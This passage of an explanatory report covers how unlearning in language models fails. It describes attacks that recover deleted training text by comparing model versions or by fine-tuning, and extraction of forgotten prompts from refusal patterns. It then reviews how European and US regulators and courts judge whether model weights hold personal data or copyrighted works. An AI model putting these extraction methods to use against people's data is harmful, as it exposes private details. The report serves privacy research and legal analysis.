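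The researchers deleted eight texts at a time from models that had made five training passes over them. They tested 36 combinations of three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, six unlearning methods and two datasets. In 32 combinations, the recovery method reproduced at least 90% of the texts word for word. The lowest rate was 61%. Deleting 128 texts at once reduced the rate to between 71% and 74% for the one model they tested this way. The texts were mostly single sentences that the models had memorized well, so these rates would not apply to a page that a commercial model had processed once.

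Retraining gave much better protection but did not eliminate the leak. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, *TRACE* recovered 51% of the texts after NPO and 5% after retraining without them. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) also found leakage after exact unlearning, for an attacker who already had the beginning of each deleted text. On a small model trained on MUSE, the attacker extracted about 10% of the texts in full using the old version alone and about 22% using both versions.

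Releasing a model before and after deleting a record allows differencing, the same problem as publishing one salary total for 40 employees and another for 39. The retrained model passes the leave-one-out test by itself because it never used the deleted record. The pair fails because, without that record, the developer would have trained both models on the same data and they would differ only by chance. Subtracting the salary totals gives the missing salary exactly. Comparing two separately trained models is noisier, because they differ in many ways unrelated to the deleted record. Approximate unlearning starts from the old weights and changes them because of that record, so the difference reveals much more about it.

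Training the original model with differential privacy would limit this leak. If the developer retrains independently of that model, only the original run used the record, so that run's ε also limits what the two models together can reveal about the record.

An unlearned model can also reveal information to an attacker who has no older version to compare it with. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) shows that an attacker who sees only a model's text responses can use the strength of its refusals to work out which questions it was made to forget. A refusal could therefore draw attention to someone who had asked for privacy, whereas retraining would not leave this kind of sign.

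### Methods that held up better

RMU resisted recovery in *PrivUn*, but it had the highest leakage rate in the Microsoft and Massachusetts study. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Zephyr, an open model, after RMU raised its accuracy on the forgotten questions by 28 percentage points from near chance. The three versions of Llama 3.1 whose general abilities were most damaged regained at most about one point. Low recovery can therefore mean that the method has broken the model, and a good result on one model may not carry over to another.

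Newer methods try to remove information from deeper in the model while doing less damage. Chen and colleagues constrained several layers at once, which cut recovery after fine-tuning to about 30% and preserved far more of the model's usefulness than RMU. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) reports the lowest recovery rate of the methods it compared, though some information still came back in other languages and longer conversations.

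### Keeping facts outside the weights

A limited memory language model learns to write from its training text but looks up facts in a separate database. The developer can then remove a fact by deleting its entry, without changing the weights.

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, deleted facts from 13 such databases, and any entries that stated the same fact under another name. They ran 12,228 tests with the database switched off and again with it on. With the database off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of tests, so its weights held almost none of these facts.

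With the database on, the model still produced some answers from similar entries after deletion. Exact answers fell from about 46% before deletion to about 1% with the database released with the model, but only from about 33% to 14% with databases to which the researchers had added differently worded entries leading to the same answers. The woman with 50 pages would have a similar problem if the database described her in 50 different ways. Still, searching a database for remaining entries is far easier than searching billions of weights.

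Even before any deletion, the model built with this design answered fewer than half the questions exactly, and most existing models do not work this way. The design also does not remove copies held outside the model. Xu and colleagues note that information removed from a model can survive in search indexes, caches and an assistant's saved memories, and can return from there.

### When suppression is enough

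Many people mainly want a chatbot to stop saying something about them. If a company keeps the weights private, does not allow fine-tuning and checks every answer, blocking a phone number will stop most casual users from getting it. A publisher that objects only to verbatim copying may also be satisfied if the copying stops.

Blocking or correcting the answer is also the practical remedy for invented accusations, such as the one against Arve Hjalmar Holmen, because there is no record to delete.

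A developer who releases the weights cannot rely on suppression and needs to remove the information before release.

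## How regulators and courts have judged the claim

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when a company processed it unlawfully. Whether a developer must remove someone's details from a trained model therefore depends partly on whether the weights count as personal data. If they don't, the right covers the training files and the chatbot's answers, but not the model. Similarly, some copyright claims depend on whether the weights contain a copy of the owner's work.

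Regulators and judges have disagreed on both points. They apply legal definitions to the evidence the parties give them, so their decisions show what they accept as proof but do not settle how much models memorize.

### Two views of what the weights hold

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority published a discussion paper arguing that language models do not store personal data. It reasoned that a model holds only tokens, which are often fragments of words, and numbers that describe how the tokens relate to each other. On this view, people can request access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's answers, but not for the contents of the model itself. The authority acknowledged extraction attacks, but argued that a correct answer does not prove that the model stored the information, and that an attack may take disproportionate effort.

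The first reply is sound, and it is why researchers run matched comparisons. But the Hamburg argument, like the developers' remark about databases, is mainly about format. Splitting text into tokens removes no information, because software can join the tokens again. If a model predicts all ten digits of a phone number with near certainty after a person's name, it doesn't matter that each digit is a separate token.

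The EDPB took a different view that December, after the Irish data protection authority asked for its position. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that nobody can assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Information about people may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even if the model contains no separate records. Some models cannot be anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice.

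For other models, the EDPB sets two conditions. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Any assessment of these likelihoods must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost and time involved and the other information an attacker may have.

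The likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject", meaning any person whose data the developer used. A low average rate of copying is therefore not enough if the model exposes a few people. The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant".

### What a developer has to show

The developer has to provide evidence that it took effective measures to anonymise the model. If an authority cannot confirm this from the documents, it may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if no one has extracted a record.

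The EDPB suggests that authorities look at how the developer chose its sources, filtered out personal data and trained the model. It singles out differential privacy as an important technique. The documents it would like to see include test results and an analysis of the ratio between training data and parameters. Even if that ratio shows that a model is too small to hold all its training text, the model may still hold a particular phone number.

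A model that anyone can download may need more testing than one that only a company's employees can use. Output filters can make queries less likely to reveal personal data, but they may do nothing to stop someone with direct access to the model. The EDPB also warns that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence only that a model resists those attacks.

Few developers of large models could meet this standard if regulators applied it literally. Suppose a developer tests 10,000 randomly chosen people from its training data and finds no leaks. At 95% confidence, up to about 0.03% of the people in the data could still be exposed, or 30,000 out of 100 million. Regulators will probably have to accept some doubt, and the opinion does not specify how much.

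The opinion also doesn't require a comparison with a model trained without the person's data. The EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines on anonymisation propose this "leave-one-out" comparison. The opinion mentions that a model may output inaccurate personal data that it inferred statistically, but it doesn't clearly separate such guesses from memorized facts.

Developers have a strong incentive to claim that their models are anonymous. If a company trained a model unlawfully and the model retains personal data, authorities decide case by case whether its later use is lawful. Another company that deploys the model should check how the developer obtained the data. But if the developer can show that running the model involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to that use and that the unlawful training should not affect it.

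### Later rulings and a proposed new definition

In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's urgent request to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The judges found in a preliminary assessment that Meta could rely on its legitimate interests, a legal basis that requires a company to weigh its own interests against those of the people affected. They were deciding whether training could go ahead, a separate issue from whether the finished weights hold anyone's data.

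That September, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data with names replaced by codes can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not necessarily for a recipient that cannot identify anyone. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a similar rule to the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Information would not be personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject the change. The change can take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agree on it.

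The new definition would probably help developers most with text that describes people without naming them. It would help much less with a model that outputs a woman's name next to her phone number, since anyone who reads the answer can identify her.

### Requests to erase someone from a model

Italy's data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT in 2023. It told OpenAI to let people correct false statements about themselves, or have the information erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI introduced a way to request erasure and said it could not yet correct the errors. The authority allowed the service to resume without requiring OpenAI to retrain its models.

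France's authority, the CNIL, has since advised developers to consider retraining when someone exercises their rights over personal data in a model, but it accepts measures such as output filters if retraining would be disproportionate. Regulators have therefore accepted suppressing personal data in outputs when removing it from the model would be too burdensome. This is hard to reconcile with the EDPB's test for anonymity, which also considers people with direct access to the weights.

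The GDPR also gives people a right to object, which the EDPB says developers must respect whenever they rely on legitimate interests. An objection is most useful before training, when the developer can still leave the data out. People who learn about the training only from a chatbot's answer are too late to keep their data out of that model's training.

### Song lyrics in Munich

Copyright cases have produced more detailed findings about the weights. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German organisation that collects royalties for songwriters, against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. According to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the judges found that versions 4 and 4o of ChatGPT contained the lyrics in reproducible form. They held that this memorization is a reproduction under copyright law, and ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics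 and storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

OpenAI could not rely on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which permits copying works to analyse them. According to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno*, the court reasoned that the exception covers only copies needed for analysis, and that analysis does not require a model to keep whole works in its parameters. OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, and MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question* suggests that the appeal will focus on whether memorization inside a model counts as reproduction.

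The Munich Regional Court ruled the same way on July 31, 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, a company whose models generate music. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still holds the picture or song. The ruling is not yet enforceable, according to JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music*.

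The judges relied mainly on evidence that Suno's models substantially reconstructed the songs from prompts the judges considered short and open-ended. The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights* calls that description shaky, because GEMA had entered complete lyrics. The objection has some merit, but lyrics do not contain a melody, so a matching melody would still be good evidence of memorization. Testing the model with lyrics from songs written after its training would show how often it produces a similar melody by chance.

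### The contrary ruling in London

A week before the OpenAI judgment, the High Court in London ruled that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was not an infringing copy of pictures owned by Getty Images. The judge reasoned that the model did not "store or reproduce" the pictures, according to *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the legal blog IPKat. This reasoning is close to the developers' claim that a model keeps only patterns.

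The London court had different evidence before it, however. According to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law*, Getty seems to have been unable to show that the model had produced nearly identical images, and it withdrew its claim about the training. The court therefore did not have to explain how a model that stores nothing could reproduce a long work almost exactly. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025.

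EU law allows the incidental inclusion of a work in "other material", which the Munich judges held must itself be a work. The IPKat post argues that the directive does not require this, and that rare, unintentional memorization in a model with another main purpose might qualify. If OpenAI won on this argument, the lyrics could still be in the weights, but the court would have held their presence lawful.

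### When is a text easy enough to extract?

US courts have not yet decided whether a model can be a copy of a work it memorized. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), several authors sued Meta for using their books to train its Llama models. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) quotes the judge's finding that an expert could not get any model to generate more than fifty words and punctuation marks from the authors' books. The judge treated this mainly as evidence about harm to the market for the books, and did not analyse whether the weights were copies.

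The finding covered only the plaintiffs' books, not everything Llama had memorized. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) contrast two books that Meta had trained on. Llama 3.1 reproduced *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost in full, but the same procedure failed on *Sandman Slim*, a novel by the plaintiff Richard Kadrey. The model mentioned some of the novel's characters but did not reproduce its text.

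Lemley, a law professor, and Cooper, a computer scientist who led several of the extraction studies, predict that US courts will take a functional approach, treating a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract from it. They consider this the most likely result under current law but find it unsatisfying as policy.

If the weights contain a copy, making the model infringes copyright, and so does downloading it to another server, even if nobody ever asks for the text. Fair use, the US rule that permits some unlicensed copying, might still excuse the copying. If the model only holds information that could help someone produce a copy, an output might infringe, but the model itself probably would not. Lemley has represented the defendants in some of these cases, including *Kadrey*, but had no clients as of July 2026.

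Lemley and Cooper recognise that their legal test differs from the technical definition of memorization. Memorized text is in the weights whether or not anyone manages to extract it. The term "straightforward" is also hard to apply to text that a model outputs only sometimes. They write that, for many works, a model may produce hundreds of outputs that don't match along with one exact 50-token passage.

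The test also requires much more than the EDPB's. Suppose a model outputs a man's home address once in every 1,000 attempts. Most people would not call the address straightforward to extract, but someone who made 1,000 automated requests would have a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, which is not an insignificant likelihood.

### The first case at the EU's top court

The Munich judges noted that the CJEU might soon clarify the European rules in *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian publisher is suing over news articles used by the Gemini chatbot, but the case may not settle the status of memorized text. In November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose advice does not bind the court, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training. The CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release on his opinion, explains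 that there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of them.

Szpunar discussed training anyway. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports the view that the text and data mining exception usually covers training if the developer has lawful access to the works and respects owners' machine-readable objections. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, warns that some views on hypothetical questions are provisional. The judges have begun deliberating but have not set a date for their ruling.

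### From copyright to privacy

The Munich rulings make it harder to argue that, as a matter of law, weights cannot contain training material, but they don't show that a model has memorized a private person's details. The songs in these cases were well known, and their words or recordings appear all over the internet, whereas a private address may appear on one or two pages.

Length affects both the risk and the proof. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 95%, it will produce a ten-digit phone number, with one token per digit, about 60% of the time, but a 50-token passage only about 8% of the time:

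$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60,\qquad 0.95^{50}\approx 0.08$$

A short record can therefore be easier to extract than a long passage that the model predicts equally well. But unlike a long match, which practically rules out coincidence, a short answer such as a home town or an email address may be a good guess, so the person affected would have to show more than a correct answer.

Copyright and data protection law also protect different things. Copyright covers an article's wording but not its facts, so a model that reports a woman's illness in new words may infringe nobody's copyright, even though data protection law covers the fact of her illness. A model that recites a song may harm its publisher without revealing anything about a private individual.

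### Who has to prove what

In a copyright case, the owner generally has to prove that the model copied a particular work. Developers benefit when the owner's expert uses a weak attack, and a finding about one book protects nobody else. The EDPB puts the burden of proof on the developer, which suits privacy better because most people lack the expertise to attack a model and have no reason to suspect that it contains their details. But the GDPR does not generally require a regulator to approve a model before release, so the first real examination may come after people have downloaded it.

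The Census Bureau applied a stricter standard to its 2020 tables. It chose the amount of noise before publication, using differential privacy, a method whose mathematical limit also covers attacks nobody has thought of. It also attacked a version of the tables and checked the results against confidential answers, with a separate check for the people most at risk. A developer could do part of this before releasing a model, because it has the training text and can plant or withhold records. The EDPB recommends considering such tests and differential privacy but requires neither.

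Agencies have not always required so much. The Census Bureau released detailed block tables for the 2010 census, assuming that totals were safer than records. The Hamburg authority reasoned similarly from the format of the weights. The Commerce Department's 2026 order banning noise does not require the Bureau to test new tables against a reconstruction attack before publishing them.
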